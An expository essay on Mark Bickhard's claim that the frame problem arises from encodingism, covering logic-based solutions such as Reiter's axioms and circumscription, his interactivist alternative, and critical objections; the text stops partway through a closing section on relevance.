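# Mark Bickhard's argument that the frame problem is an artifact of encodingism

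## The frame problem and the theory Bickhard blames for it

The frame problem is the difficulty of saying how a reasoning system keeps track of what its actions change and what they leave alone. Mark Bickhard, a psychologist and philosopher at Lehigh University, argues that it results from a mistaken theory of representation. *Why Children Don’t have to Solve the Frame Problems* argues that the problem arises only for theories that treat every representation as an encoding, an element that stands for something by corresponding to it.

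The name "frame problem" dates from 1969, when the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes published a method for making machines reason about actions by logical deduction. A programmer writes formulas for the facts of a starting situation and the effects of each action, and the machine deduces what will be true after a series of actions. McCarthy and Hayes found that they also had to write formulas for what each action leaves unchanged, and that these formulas multiplied quickly. Philosophers later borrowed the name for the broader question of how any thinker takes account of what is relevant without checking everything it believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* distinguishes the narrow problem in logic from the wide one about thinking in general. Work on the two has had very different results, and Bickhard's argument depends on the wide one.

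### The narrow frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem while trying to prove the trivial claim that a person can start a conversation with someone by looking up a telephone number and dialing it. Their axioms (the formulas a system takes as given) covered the effects of looking up and of dialing. As *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* recounts, the proof still failed, because the axioms did not rule out that looking up the number would make the caller's telephone disappear. McCarthy and Hayes had to add that looking up the number changes neither the caller's possessions nor the other person's location.

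The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a simpler case with two actions, painting and moving. There is one axiom for the effect of each: after someone paints an object a certain color, it has that color, and after someone moves an object to a certain place, it is in that place. Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that it is now blue and in the garden. But the two axioms imply only that it is in the garden, since they are consistent with the move having changed its color. To get the right answer, the programmer has to add two "frame axioms", which state that moving an object doesn't change its color and that painting it doesn't change its position.

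Two extra axioms are no burden, but the number grows with the product of actions and properties. A domain with M actions and N properties that can change has M × N action-property pairs. In most of these pairs the action has no effect on the property, and each such pair needs a frame axiom, so the programmer must write nearly M × N of them. With 50 actions and 200 properties, there are 10,000 pairs. If each action changes four properties, 200 pairs need effect axioms and the other 9,800 need frame axioms. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, puts the worst case at twice the product, because he counts one axiom for a property that stays true and another for a property that stays false. The programmer has to think of all these axioms without leaving any out, and the machine has to reason efficiently with them.

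The solution that textbooks now teach comes from Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, who organized the axioms by property. For each property, the programmer gathers everything that can make it true and everything that can make it false, and combines the two lists in a single "successor state axiom":

F(x, do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s))

Here F is the property, x is the object, s is a situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in s. The expression γ⁺ gives the conditions under which the action makes F true, and γ⁻ gives those under which it makes F false. In words, the object has the property after the action if and only if the action gave it the property, or it already had the property and the action did not take it away.

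Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, work this out for the property of being broken. An object is broken after an action if and only if one of three conditions holds: the action was dropping it and it is fragile, the action was a bomb exploding next to it, or it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. Because this axiom covers every action, it also implies that an unbroken vase stays unbroken when somebody opens a door or turns on a light, so nobody has to write separate frame axioms for those actions.

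Reiter's scheme needs one successor state axiom for each property and one precondition axiom for each action, which specifies when the action is possible. For instance, a robot can pick up an object if and only if it is holding nothing, the object is not too heavy, and the robot is next to it. With the example's 200 properties and 50 actions, that makes 250 axioms instead of nearly 10,000. Soutchanski points out that this total excludes the axioms that distinguish one action from another. For 50 actions, there are 1,225 axioms to keep each pair of names distinct and 50 more about the actions' arguments, but a program can generate all of these from the list of names.

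McCarthy had earlier hoped to do without frame axioms by having the system assume as little abnormal change as the other axioms allow. In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Lifschitz describes the counterexample that defeated this idea, the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man named Fred. The theory permits an outcome in which the gun becomes unloaded for no reason and Fred survives, because the abnormal change to the gun prevents an abnormal change to Fred.

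Logicians have since "more-or-less solved" the narrow technical problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Reiter's basic version only handles actions that happen one at a time, have definite results and take no time, but other researchers have extended the methods. The solution relies on what Soutchanski calls the causal completeness assumption, which is that the axioms for a property cover every way it can change. Soutchanski also ignores all "minor" obstacles to an action and treats the stated preconditions as complete. Both assumptions are harmless for blocks on a table.

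### The wide frame problem

Outside such small worlds, it is hard to see how anyone could complete the list. In Bickhard's example, carrying a book next door will leave its color unchanged, unless the route passes through a paint shower, unless someone holds an umbrella over the book, and so on. The walls will stay where they are, unless the book is resting on a pressure switch attached to a bomb, unless the switch signals by radio and there is shielding in between, and so on.

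A successor state axiom for color could include the paint shower as another cause of change and the umbrella as a condition on that cause. It could also cover any other exception the programmer has thought of. Bickhard objects that the list of exceptions is endless, because a suitable context or history can overturn any assumption about which events affect which features of the world. A system that had to represent all these connections, and everything that might defeat them, would have an unlimited task.

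His other examples are beliefs that have nothing to do with action. He believes that large red trucks at high speed can hurt him, that trucks with polka dots can too, and that the moon is not made of green cheese, caviar or gold. Nobody learned these things one at a time, and most people have never had reason to think of them. Bickhard asks how anyone could learn so many beliefs, how a brain could hold them, and how a person could take them all into account when deciding what to do. The last question is the wide frame problem proper.

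The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised this question in 1978, asking how a creature with many beliefs could update them after acting so that they stay roughly true. Jerry Fodor asked in 1983 how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to re-evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their worry with a robot that stores its beliefs as sentences and takes a cup out of a cupboard. The robot needs to change its sentence about the cup's location, but not those about the room temperature and the teapot. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the robot also needs to update the spoon's location.

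The robot could check every sentence it stores after each movement, but this would be hopelessly slow for a machine with as many beliefs as a person. It could instead revise only the facts that bear directly on its task and leave the rest as they are. The computer scientist Drew McDermott named this the "sleeping dog" strategy. It is fast, and most symbolic AI programs use some version of it, but a robot that follows it may overlook the spoon. Philosophers want to know how the robot could ever establish that it had revised everything that needed revising. Fodor compared this to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking.

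Bickhard uses "the frame problems" to cover the narrow problem, the wide problem and their relatives. He presents them as having resisted several decades of attempts at solution. When he was writing, this was still true of the wide problem but not of the narrow one, for which Reiter and others had workable answers. His argument is therefore best read as being about the wide problem, where the difficulty is foreseeing what might matter rather than writing it down briefly.

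People cope with this difficulty all the time, and infants learn to. Bickhard suggests that either researchers have not found the solution yet, or the problem is an artifact of a false assumption in the theories that give rise to it. He argues for the second explanation and calls the frame problems a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes an assumption by showing that it has an impossible consequence, in this case that nobody could keep up with the world while acting in it.

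### Encodings and encodingism

The assumption Bickhard has in mind concerns representation, which is how a state of a mind or machine can be about something. His model of an encoding is Morse code, in which three dots stand for the letter S. The dots represent S because they have a known correspondence with it, and anyone who has learned the code can translate between them.

Bickhard grants that genuine encodings exist and are useful. Morse code, for example, lets people send letters over a telegraph wire by turning them into dots and dashes, which the wire can carry. The code changes the form of a representation that its users already have. To use it, they must know the code, what it encodes, and how the two correspond. Three dots get their content from the letter S, and someone who had no idea of the letter S could not acquire one from the dots.

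Encodingism is Bickhard's name for the assumption that *all* representation works in this way. Few of the people he accuses of it would use the word, and most of them are not thinking of conventional codes. A typical case is the view that activity in the optic tract, the nerve pathway from the eyes into the brain, encodes properties of the light that falls on the retina. That correspondence holds because the light causes the activity, not because anyone agreed on it. According to information semantics, one thing represents another by carrying information about it, which here generally means being correlated with it. A stricter version admits only correlations that follow from a law of nature. Bickhard considers all of these views encodingism, along with most of cognitive science, AI and developmental psychology.

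Bickhard has many arguments against encodingism, among them that a theory of correspondences cannot account for a representation that exists but is wrong. Two others need to be kept apart. The first follows directly from the Morse case. If encodings only borrow content, they cannot be its original source, since a mind would already have to represent the world in order to set up codes for it. Solving the wide frame problem would not affect this argument. The second is the argument from the frame problem, which depends on the claim that encodings must carry their content explicitly.

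### The book and the later paper

Both arguments are part of Bickhard's long-running critique of the standard approach to representation. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993), he called that approach logically incoherent at its root. The fullest statement of the critique came two years later in *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science: Impasse and Solution* (1995), which he wrote with Loren Terveen. They argued that a single conceptual flaw, encodingism, caused the troubles of many seemingly unrelated research projects. They examined SOAR, a general problem-solving architecture; CYC, an attempt to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand; neural networks, then often called parallel distributed processing; and robots built from layers of simple behaviors. Their survey also covered the frame problems. They proposed an alternative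 called interactivism, on which representation arises from an agent's anticipations of what it can do next.

The later paper, *Why Children Don't Have to Solve the Frame Problems* (*Developmental Review* 21(2), 2001), makes the frame problems its main subject. Its central claim is not new, and Bickhard refers to the 1995 book when he calls the frame problems a reductio. But the paper is for a different audience, so he stresses a different difficulty. An engineer can at least try to give a robot its beliefs ready-made, whereas a child has to acquire them. Bickhard observes that there has not been enough time since the origin of the universe for a child to learn an unbounded stock of beliefs one by one. He argues that if encodingism required children to do so, it would make development impossible and could not be the foundation of a science of development.

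## Why explicit encodings are said to produce the problem

### The argument step by step

Bickhard makes his argument in ordinary prose, but it divides naturally into numbered steps:

1. An encoding must carry explicit content. A system that encodes something must contain a distinct element, or combination of elements, for it.
2. The things that might bear on an action are unbounded, and any assumption about which of them matter is open to exceptions.
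3. A finite system cannot hold unboundedly many explicit items or compute with them.
4. People, including children, do take account of what bears on their actions.
5. So their representations cannot all be explicit, and therefore cannot all be encodings.

The demand for explicit content comes from the idea that an encoding represents something by corresponding to it. For example, nobody could send the letter S in a version of Morse code that had no code for it. Bickhard holds that an encoding without explicit content would encode nothing, so it would not be a representation. He concludes that a system needs at least one separate element for each thing or property it encodes.

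Bickhard uses "unbounded" to mean that nobody can set an upper limit in advance. He leaves open whether the possibilities are infinite in number, because the count depends on the notation used to list them. This makes the step to premise 3 less secure than it looks, since a mind could hold a finite stock of beliefs and add to it as questions come up, just as a diary is finite on any given day but has no upper limit on its length. Bickhard needs the stronger claim that people are already sensitive to more possibilities than they could have stored. His evidence is that people respond correctly to cases they have never considered, such as a moon made of caviar. But a person could work out that answer when asked, so the argument depends on whether working it out is any more feasible than storing it.

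In the version about children, Bickhard adapts his point about the age of the universe from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had used it against the theory that language consists of learned associations. Assuming the beliefs are inborn would not help, because a genome is also finite.

Bickhard presents the whole argument as a reductio of encodingism, but its conclusion is weaker than he wants. Even if some representations are implicit, others could still be encodings, possibly including the most basic ones. To rule this out, he needs his separate claim that encodings only borrow content. He argues that X may stand in for Y, and Y for Z, but the chain must end somewhere, and a symbol at the lowest level has no other symbol to borrow from. One can say only that it represents whatever it represents, which gives it no content. If this is right, the lowest level must consist of something other than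 encodings.

### A two-state machine and an infinite class

An example from formal language theory, the study of sets of strings of symbols, makes the contrast between explicit and implicit representation more exact. If strings are made of the letters a and b, and each letter stands only for itself, then "abba" encodes only the string abba, and a list of such encodings covers only as many strings as it has entries.

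A machine with two states, Even and Odd, starts in Even and reads a string one letter at a time. It switches states when it reads an a and stays in the same state when it reads a b. It accepts the string if it finishes in Even. On "abba" the machine moves to Odd, stays there for the two b's and returns to Even, so it accepts. On "ab" it finishes in Odd and rejects.

The machine has only two states and four transitions, yet it accepts every string with an even number of a's. There are infinitely many such strings, since adding a b to one always gives another, and no string of a's and b's encodes the whole class. In *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, Bickhard describes the final states of such systems as implicitly defining classes. Here the class consists of the strings that leave the machine in the state Even, and nothing in the machine lists or names them.

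One objection is that a short expression does the same job. Computer scientists can write this infinite class in eleven symbols, as (b\*ab\*a)\*b\*, where the star means "repeat any number of times, including zero". The part in parentheses produces a block with exactly two a's and any number of b's before each, so repeating it always gives an even number of a's. The final b\* allows for b's at the end.

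Bickhard could reply that the expression depends on special symbols that need an interpreter. The stars and parentheses are instructions for producing or recognizing strings, not letters of the original alphabet. Someone who took the star for a third letter would see only a single string.

This reply does not show that machines can represent more than expressions can. The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved that expressions of this kind and finite-state machines define exactly the same classes. The two-state machine also has a one-line description that another machine can read and carry out. Finite-state machines also have limits. None accepts exactly the strings with equal numbers of a's and b's, because it would have to track a difference that can exceed its number of states. More powerful machines can do this, but there are more classes of strings than finite descriptions, so even they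 must leave most classes undefined.

The two-state machine's advantage is that it works without an interpreter. This matters for the charge that encodings borrow their content, but much less for the frame problem, where the difficulty is the amount of storage and computation. A computer can translate (b\*ab\*a)\*b\* into the two-state machine, and the translating program needs no prior information about the class. Bickhard could answer that the running program then defines the class, while the expression is only a recipe for it. But the same is true of every classical AI program, since each combines explicit formulas with a procedure that uses them.

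Bickhard himself insists that sorting strings is also not enough to represent them. A final state carries no content about the class of strings that leads to it. The designer knows that the machine tests for an even number of a's, but nothing in the machine represents this.

Bickhard allows that a defender of encodings could introduce a new symbol, E, for the whole class, but he calls this symbol "parasitic" because whoever defines it must already have some other way of picking out the class. His example is flattery. Nobody could list all the circumstances they would find flattering. The word "flattering" covers them, but it is useful only to someone who can already recognize flattery.

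### Implicit definition in logic

Bickhard takes the term "implicit definition" from logic. The mathematician David Hilbert argued that the axioms of geometry define "point" and "line" without saying what points and lines are. Points and lines can be anything that satisfies the axioms. For example, pairs of numbers can serve as points. In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard explains that a set of sentences implicitly defines the class of all structures, or "models", that would make the sentences true.

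Logicians also use the term when a theory fixes what a single word applies to. Suppose a theory has three axioms: every mother is female, every mother has a child, and every female with a child is a mother. No single axiom defines "mother", but anyone who knows who is female and who has children can work out who the mothers are. The theory also implies the explicit definition that someone is a mother if and only if she is female and has a child.

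According to a theorem of the Dutch logician Evert Beth, this is no accident. The theorem concerns first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". It compares models of a theory that contain the same objects and agree on every predicate except one, P. If such models must always agree on P as well, then, as van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, states the result, the theory implies an explicit definition:

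∀x (P(x) ↔ φ(x))

Here φ is a formula that does not contain P. Implicit and explicit definition in this sense are therefore equally powerful. Doyle (1985) remarks in *Circumscription and Implicit Definability* that logicians use the theorem only as an excuse for ignoring implicit definitions.

Bickhard replies that the equivalence between implicit and explicit definition is only extensional, so the two definitions pick out the same things but may differ in other ways. He also points out that Beth's theorem applies to first-order logic with infinite models allowed. In the other combinations of logics and models that researchers have examined, implicit definition is either as powerful as explicit definition or more powerful.

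The extra power does little to support Bickhard's argument, because the frame problem does not come from a shortage of definable classes. The point about extension is more useful to him. Beth's theorem guarantees that an explicit formula exists, but the formula may be far too long to use. It is still finite, however, and may apply to infinitely many things, so explicit definition is compatible with unbounded application.

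### The objection from logic

One of the main uses of logic is to cover unboundedly many cases with finitely many symbols. A system that stores "the moon is made of rock" and "nothing made of rock is made of any other material" doesn't need separate sentences to say that the moon isn't made of cheese, caviar or gold. Each of Reiter's successor state axioms likewise contains a variable for the action, so it covers every action.

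Formulas can also deal with exceptions that nobody has listed. McCarthy designed a technique called circumscription to do this. In one case Doyle discusses, someone wants to row a boat across a river. Countless things could go wrong, and a reasoner who had to rule them out one by one would never set off. Instead, the reasoner assumes they would know of any problem and, knowing of none, concludes that nothing is wrong.

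Doyle gives the formal rule as a schema, a pattern that yields a separate axiom for each condition Q that someone puts into it:

[A(Q) ∧ ∀x (Q(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Q(x))

A(P) stands for the system's axioms about P, and A(Q) for the same axioms with Q in place of P. Suppose the only axioms are that b₁ and b₂ are blocks. Let P be the condition of being a block, and let Q be the condition of being either b₁ or b₂. Q satisfies the axioms, and everything that meets Q is a block. The schema then implies that every block is either b₁ or b₂, which excludes every other candidate without naming any. The same reasoning excludes every obstacle to crossing the river that the axioms don't require.

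Bickhard could reply that schemas like this already rely on implicit definition. Doyle's analysis gives this some support because it treats implicit definition as the informal aim of circumscription, though circumscription does not always achieve it. For example, if the axioms establish only that b₁ or b₂ is a block, there are two smallest possible sets of blocks, one containing only b₁ and the other only b₂.

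If quantified axioms and default assumptions count as implicit, as this reply has it, encodingism becomes the view that a system needs a separate element for every case it takes into account. Bickhard's argument then refutes a view with no obvious adherents in logic-based AI. McCarthy and Hayes used quantified formulas in the paper that introduced the frame problem, and Doyle took it for granted in 1985 that a reasoner must never even consider most possibilities.

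Encodingism could instead be the view that basic symbols get their content from correspondences and combine, by the rules of logic and grammar, into sentences about any number of cases. Many people hold this view. But it allows a finite system to store content about unboundedly many things, so the argument about storage no longer works against it.

A narrower version of the argument survives. Bickhard says that with explicit representations, everything depends on the notation and its basic categories. A quantified axiom covers every instance of the categories the notation can express, but nothing else. Suppose a robot has no symbol for paint showers. A general axiom about things that apply color could still cover them, but only if the robot recognized a paint shower as one of those things. The robot would then have to recognize exceptions instead of storing them. Bickhard may be right that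 no fixed vocabulary can cover everything that might matter. But this claim is about how well a vocabulary fits the world, and it doesn't follow from the number of possible cases.

The objection from logic also doesn't address how much computation is needed. Two axioms may imply that the moon isn't made of caviar, but a system with a million axioms still has to find the few that matter for what it is doing. Doyle considers ignoring possibilities much harder than ignoring impossibilities. Logic defines precisely what is impossible given certain information, but a reasoner has to choose which of the remaining possibilities it can reasonably ignore. This is the wide frame problem again, and it may arise from the need to choose rather than from the use of explicit representations.

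### Mental models, kangaroos and toy blocks

Bickhard also applies his argument to psychological theories that don't use logical formulas. Philip Johnson-Laird proposed that people reason by building mental models, structures whose parts stand for the things in a situation. The developmental psychologist Josef Perner used this idea to explain pretend play. He compared a mental model to a sandbox where officers plan a battle, using blocks of wood as tanks. The officers can lay out the battlefield as it is or as it might become.

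Alan Leslie had argued that a child who pretends must have a representation of a representation, because the child has to represent the play situation as unreal. Perner replied that the child needs only several models, each marked as actual, past, possible or pretend.

Bickhard agrees with Perner that pretending doesn't require representations of representations, but he argues that Perner's models run into the frame problem. Each model is of one particular situation, so a child would need a separate model for every possibility it takes into account. Bickhard also asks where one model stops and the next begins, for instance whether a child's bedroom and living room belong to the same model. It is also unclear how to model a playroom that the child hasn't visited for a week, since the child won't know where all the toys are. The markers also need an interpreter, just as the blocks of wood need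 the officers to interpret them.

Johnson-Laird's work mostly concerns deduction. One of his problems starts from the premises that all of the bankers are athletes and none of the councillors are bankers. A reasoner imagines some bankers who are athletes and some councillors who are not bankers, then looks for a conclusion that holds in every arrangement that fits the premises. Johnson-Laird concludes that some of the athletes, the ones who are bankers, are not councillors. Bickhard objects that this follows only if there are any bankers, which the premises don't assert. Imagining a few typical bankers makes it easy to assume that some exist.

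His other objection is closer to the frame problem. A conclusion is necessary only if it holds in all possible models, so the reasoner has to know that no model is missing. There are few models to check with two short premises, but Bickhard expects their number to explode for someone moving around a real room.

This criticism attributes a stronger claim to the theory than it needs. In Johnson-Laird's models, a few typical bankers stand for the whole category, so one model can cover many situations. People could also build models as they need them instead of storing one for every possibility. Bickhard concedes that his questions have somewhat less force against Johnson-Laird, who offers a theory of reasoning and not necessarily one of representation in general. The question of which models to build remains, but the number of possible models doesn't show that a reasoner could never choose well.

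Some frame problems concern events that nobody expects. In one of Bickhard's examples, a kangaroo without a tail would topple over, but not if it had learned to use crutches well. Nobody has acted in this case, so a system can't save effort by using the sleeping dog strategy of revising only what an action has changed. Bickhard argues that an encoding theory needs separate representations for what is possible and what is necessary, each with an explicit marker of its status. The example is awkward for him too, because he explains representation by the interactions open to an agent, and few people have any prospect of interacting with a tailless kangaroo.

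The same problem can arise within a single object. In setting out his own theory, Bickhard observes that a child can turn a toy block, throw it or hide it, and the block will still offer the same views and ways of handling it. Burning or crushing the block would end most of these. A system that encoded each of the block's properties separately would also have to encode how every possible treatment affects each property, along with the exceptions. As with the paint shower, a general axiom could shorten the list by stating that the block keeps its shape unless something destroys it. The system would still have to recognize which events would destroy the block.

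## How anticipating interactions is said to avoid the problem

Interactivism begins with the problem of what an organism should do next. A bacterium solves it without choosing. It keeps swimming while the sugar around it gets more concentrated, and when the concentration falls, it tumbles briefly and sets off in a new direction. A frog has more options. In *Interactivism*, Bickhard describes one that could flick its tongue at either of two flies or at a worm, or jump into the water because a hawk's shadow is passing over. To select one of these options, the frog needs a way to keep track of what it can currently do, and Bickhard argues that representation originates in meeting this need.

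### Outcomes, indications and errors

Every interaction leaves the animal in some internal state, called the internal outcome. The outcome depends partly on how the animal is organized and partly on what it is interacting with, so the same visual scan may end in state S in one place and state R in another. The outcomes therefore sort environments into types. An S-type environment is any in which the scan ends in S. Bickhard calls this sorting differentiation. When the scan ends in S, the animal can tell that it is in an S-type environment and not an R-type one, but it can't tell what S-type environments are like.

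State S becomes useful if evolution or learning has linked it to further action. Reaching S then sets up an indication that another interaction is now possible and would end in a certain outcome. One outcome can set up several indications, and one interaction can make another possible, as when opening a refrigerator lets someone take out a drink. The animal selects an interaction according to its goals and carries it out, which may or may not produce the indicated outcome.

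A goal can be a set point, like the temperature setting on a thermostat, which keeps a process running until the system reaches it. The goals need not be representations. If they were, the theory's explanation of representation would be circular.

Set notation makes it clear what an indication claims. Let E(X, o) be the set of environments in which interaction X would end in outcome o. If A is the scan, and its outcome S indicates that interaction B would end in T, the animal is relying on this rule:

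E(A, S) ⊆ E(B, T)

Under this rule, B would end in T in every environment where A ends in S. On a given occasion, the indication is true if the present environment belongs to E(B, T) and false otherwise. An animal that tries B and doesn't reach T has found a counterexample to the rule. If it does reach T, the indication was true that time, but the rule may still fail in another environment.

In Bickhard's account, a representation can exist and still be wrong because a system can indicate that an interaction is available even when the interaction would fail. If a state could represent a fly only by corresponding to one, then without a fly there would be no correspondence, and so no representation to be mistaken.

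Bickhard also requires that the animal itself be able to detect its errors, since otherwise it could not correct its behavior or learn. In *The interactivist model* (2009), he argues that it does this by comparing the outcome it anticipated with the outcome it reached. This comparison takes place inside the animal, which is his reply to an old skeptical argument that nobody can check their own representations because they would have to step outside themselves to compare them with the world.

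The reply works, but it doesn't set interactivism apart as clearly as he suggests. A classical robot could also predict a sensor reading and compare it with the actual one. Bickhard could answer that the robot's prediction is an indication in his sense. But then a system full of encodings can also detect its own errors, as long as it makes predictions.

### The frog and the fly

When a fly is in range, a frog's visual scan ends in an outcome that sets up an indication that flicking the tongue in a certain direction would end in eating. Bickhard distinguishes contact from content. The frog is in contact with the fly because light from the fly helped produce the outcome. But the content of the indication is that the frog can flick its tongue and eat, and nothing in the frog represents the fly. The frog will starve if flies aren't present often enough when the scan ends this way, but it doesn't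 have to represent that fact.

According to Bickhard, encoding theories go wrong by treating contact and content as the same thing. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, so it tracks the temperature without representing it. Similarly, an animal can track a predator behind a rock by staying ready to flee, and it may represent its escape routes without representing the predator. Bickhard accepts the findings that textbooks call "sensory encoding", such as cells that respond to lines or particular sound frequencies, but he classifies them as differentiation.

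Unboundedly many flies, in any position or condition, would satisfy the frog's indication, and so would pellets tossed in front of it. Yet Bickhard's *Levels of Representationality* uses a tossed pebble as an example of error, because the frog flicks its tongue and fails to eat. The difference must lie in the internal outcome. If the frog swallows a pellet and ends up in the indicated state, the indication was true, even though the frog gained no food. In his 2009 article, however, Bickhard ties the success of an interaction to whether it helps keep the animal alive. By that standard, swallowing the pellet is a failure, which the frog may never detect.

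### The toy block

To explain how people also represent objects, Bickhard borrows from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. A child who sees one side of a toy block can turn it to see another side, then turn it back. The child can get from any view of the block, or any way of handling it, to any other, sometimes through steps in between. These interactions also stay available through most of what the child does. If the child puts the block in the toy box and leaves the room, the child can still return to them by walking back and opening the box. For Bickhard, representing the block means having a web of indications with these two properties.

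A glance at the block is enough to set up the web of anticipated interactions, although the child may use very little of it. A child who mistakes something else for a block sets up the same web, and may discover the error by looking more closely or trying to turn the thing over.

The web makes some frame axioms unnecessary. Moving the block changes how the child can get to it but not how the interactions within the web are connected, so the child needs no separate record that the block's shape and color stayed the same. Logic can also avoid such records with its general axiom that a block keeps its shape unless something destroys it, so for a real advantage Bickhard needs a way to handle the exceptions.

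### Conditions that nobody has to list

A thermostat works only if the room doesn't lose heat faster than the furnace can supply it and the temperature doesn't swing back and forth faster than the switch can respond. Bickhard calls these conditions functional presuppositions. They are facts about how the thermostat and the room fit together and, as he remarks, are not "written on the wires".

Indications also have presuppositions, which Bickhard calls dynamic presuppositions. These are the conditions that must hold in the environment for the indicated interaction to succeed. They make up the indication's content, though nothing in the agent stands for them, and the indication is true if they hold and false if they don't.

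This matters for the frame problem because an agent that doesn't represent the conditions needs no memory to store them and no computation to check them. An indication that depends on ten million conditions takes no more of either than one that depends on ten. A finite mechanism determines a class without listing its members, as the two-state machine does with strings. Here the class is all the environments in which the interaction would reach its outcome, and there is no upper limit on their number or on the properties that might make them suitable.

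But a classical program gets the same saving. Suppose it stores the rule that lifting a book results in holding it. The rule works only under countless conditions that the programmer never wrote down, and these take up no memory either. The program and Bickhard's agent store about the same amount and fail in the same circumstances, but theorists describe them differently. Bickhard counts the unwritten conditions as part of what his agent represents, while an encoding theorist would say the program's rule has exceptions it doesn't represent. The saving therefore counts only against the view that a thinker must explicitly represent a condition to act appropriately when it holds.

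### The book and the bomb

Bickhard applies his account to a glass of water. Seeing the glass indicates that one can take a drink. This indication presupposes that the glass isn't glued to the table or connected to a pressure switch and a bomb, and that the liquid isn't acid.

Suppose someone wants to carry a blue book next door. Looking at the book sets up a series of indications of what further actions would lead to. Reaching out and lifting the book would put it in hand, and walking through the door would then lead to the next room. Looking at the book there would produce the same color outcome as before, and walking back would bring the first room into view again, with its walls in place. The person stores these indications and the links between them.

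The agent stores nothing about paint showers, switches or bombs, and need never find out about them. Its indication about the book's color presupposes that nothing repaints the book on the way, and its indication about the first room presupposes that lifting the book won't bring down the walls. The agent also doesn't need to store or find out about exceptions to these exceptions. If there is a paint shower but someone holds an umbrella over the book, the color stays the same and the indication is true. If there is a bomb but shielding blocks the signal from the switch, the walls stay up.

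Now suppose the paint shower is running and there is no umbrella, so the book turns red. When the agent looks at it in the next room, the outcome differs from the one indicated, and the agent detects an error. It can act on the new outcome, and over time it may learn to tell hallways with paint showers from those without. But the agent can't tell from the error alone what changed the color, so it may have to try several explanations.

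If the bomb goes off, the indication about the first room was false, but the agent may not survive to learn from the mistake. An agent could avoid the explosion by noticing a wire under the book, but only if its scan ended in a different outcome when there was a wire and that outcome was linked to an indication of danger. Presupposing that there is no bomb takes no work, but it doesn't protect the agent if there is one.

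Some of Bickhard's other examples fit this pattern well. Walking presupposes that the floor will hold, and sitting down presupposes that the chair is not a bomb. It is harder to think of an ordinary interaction that presupposes that the moon is not made of caviar. To explain beliefs like this one, he needs indications that a person could construct but has not yet constructed.

### The situation image

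Bickhard calls the organized web of an agent's current indications its situation image or, in later work, its "situation knowledge". The indications that the agent has actually constructed form the explicit situation image, and those it could go on to construct form the implicit one. Someone looking at a glass of water could construct indications that they can empty it, then fill it with Coke, offer it to someone and win that person's heart. The agent can always add another step, so the implicit situation image is unbounded, but the agent has to store only the procedures for extending it. This is much like deriving a theorem from axioms on demand, which logic-based systems can also do.

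Everything in the situation image concerns what the agent *could* do, so indications are inherently about possibilities. A frog with two flies and a worm in range has three indications, although it can act on only one at a time. Even when no fly is present, the frog is organized so that it would set up the indication if its scan had the right outcome.

Perner's mental models needed markers to distinguish the possible from the actual, but Bickhard's account does not. When a child pretends that an eraser is a snail, the child has indications of possible interactions that are reachable only within the game, and this context replaces the marker. Bickhard holds that young children do not at first distinguish the actual, the possible and the necessary, but gradually learn to. He also acknowledges that reasoning about possibility takes more than these indications.

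The agent has to revise its situation image as it acts, as other things happen and as time passes, a process Bickhard calls apperception. He recognizes that working out complex indications takes time and computing resources, and suggests that an agent might keep a default set of them current in case it needs them. The explicit situation image can never include everything the agent might construct, so this leaves open how the agent constructs and revises the indications that matter.

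In a footnote, Bickhard also limits his claim about implicitness. The links between interactions and the webs built from them are explicit, and only the environmental conditions they connect are implicit. In the book example, the agent has to store a link between seeing the book and being able to lift it, and another link for each further thing it can do. Context requires more links, because an outcome may indicate one interaction on its own and a different one when the agent is also in some other state. The argument about memory therefore applies to the conditions behind each link, but not to the links themselves.

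### Learning by variation and selection

Bickhard argues that the agent has to construct the links itself, because they are ways of organizing its own activity and the world cannot stamp them into a passive mind as a signet ring stamps wax. The agent cannot know in advance which constructions will work, so it has to try them out and discard the ones that fail. This is learning by variation and selection, an idea he takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Apperception works in the same way, since each new indication is a guess that the next interaction may prove wrong.

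A frog that could learn might respond to the tossed pebble by starting to distinguish pebbles from flies. For Bickhard, a learner's categories are general from the beginning, because they include anything that produces the same outcome, and the main task is to divide them more finely. On many other theories, a learner starts with particular cases and generalizes from them.

Bickhard argues that a child doesn't have to learn an unbounded stock of beliefs. A child who learns to carry things from room to room doesn't have to learn separately that there are no paint showers in the way, because the skill already presupposes it. The child still has to find a skill that works, and is unlikely to hit on a complex one by chance. Bickhard expects learners to progress through simpler versions that work well enough to keep. They can also break a problem into parts or temporarily ignore some of the requirements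 for success, which he calls self-scaffolding.

Selection depends on errors that the learner survives. A child can learn about paint showers by getting a book wet, but nobody can safely learn about bombs by setting them off. Bickhard allows for heuristics, or prior knowledge about what is likely to work, which could make a person wary of a wire under a book. But he says that where this knowledge comes from also needs explaining.

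## Two tests of the argument: relevance and neural networks

On Bickhard's account, an agent doesn't have to list the conditions behind its indications. But it still has to revise the right indications when something changes and choose among those it has. If this requires finding the few relevant indications among a vast number, the agent still faces the wide frame problem in a new form. Neural networks provide a separate test. In 2001 Bickhard held that they were as ineffective against the frame problems as symbolic AI, and they now do many things that symbolic AI never did.

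### Finding the indications that matter

Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, separates several difficulties that are all called the frame problem. The computational difficulty is to limit what a thinker considers, since otherwise it will never finish. The epistemological difficulty is to ensure that most of what it considers is relevant. The representational difficulty is to organize its knowledge so that it can find the right parts at the right time.

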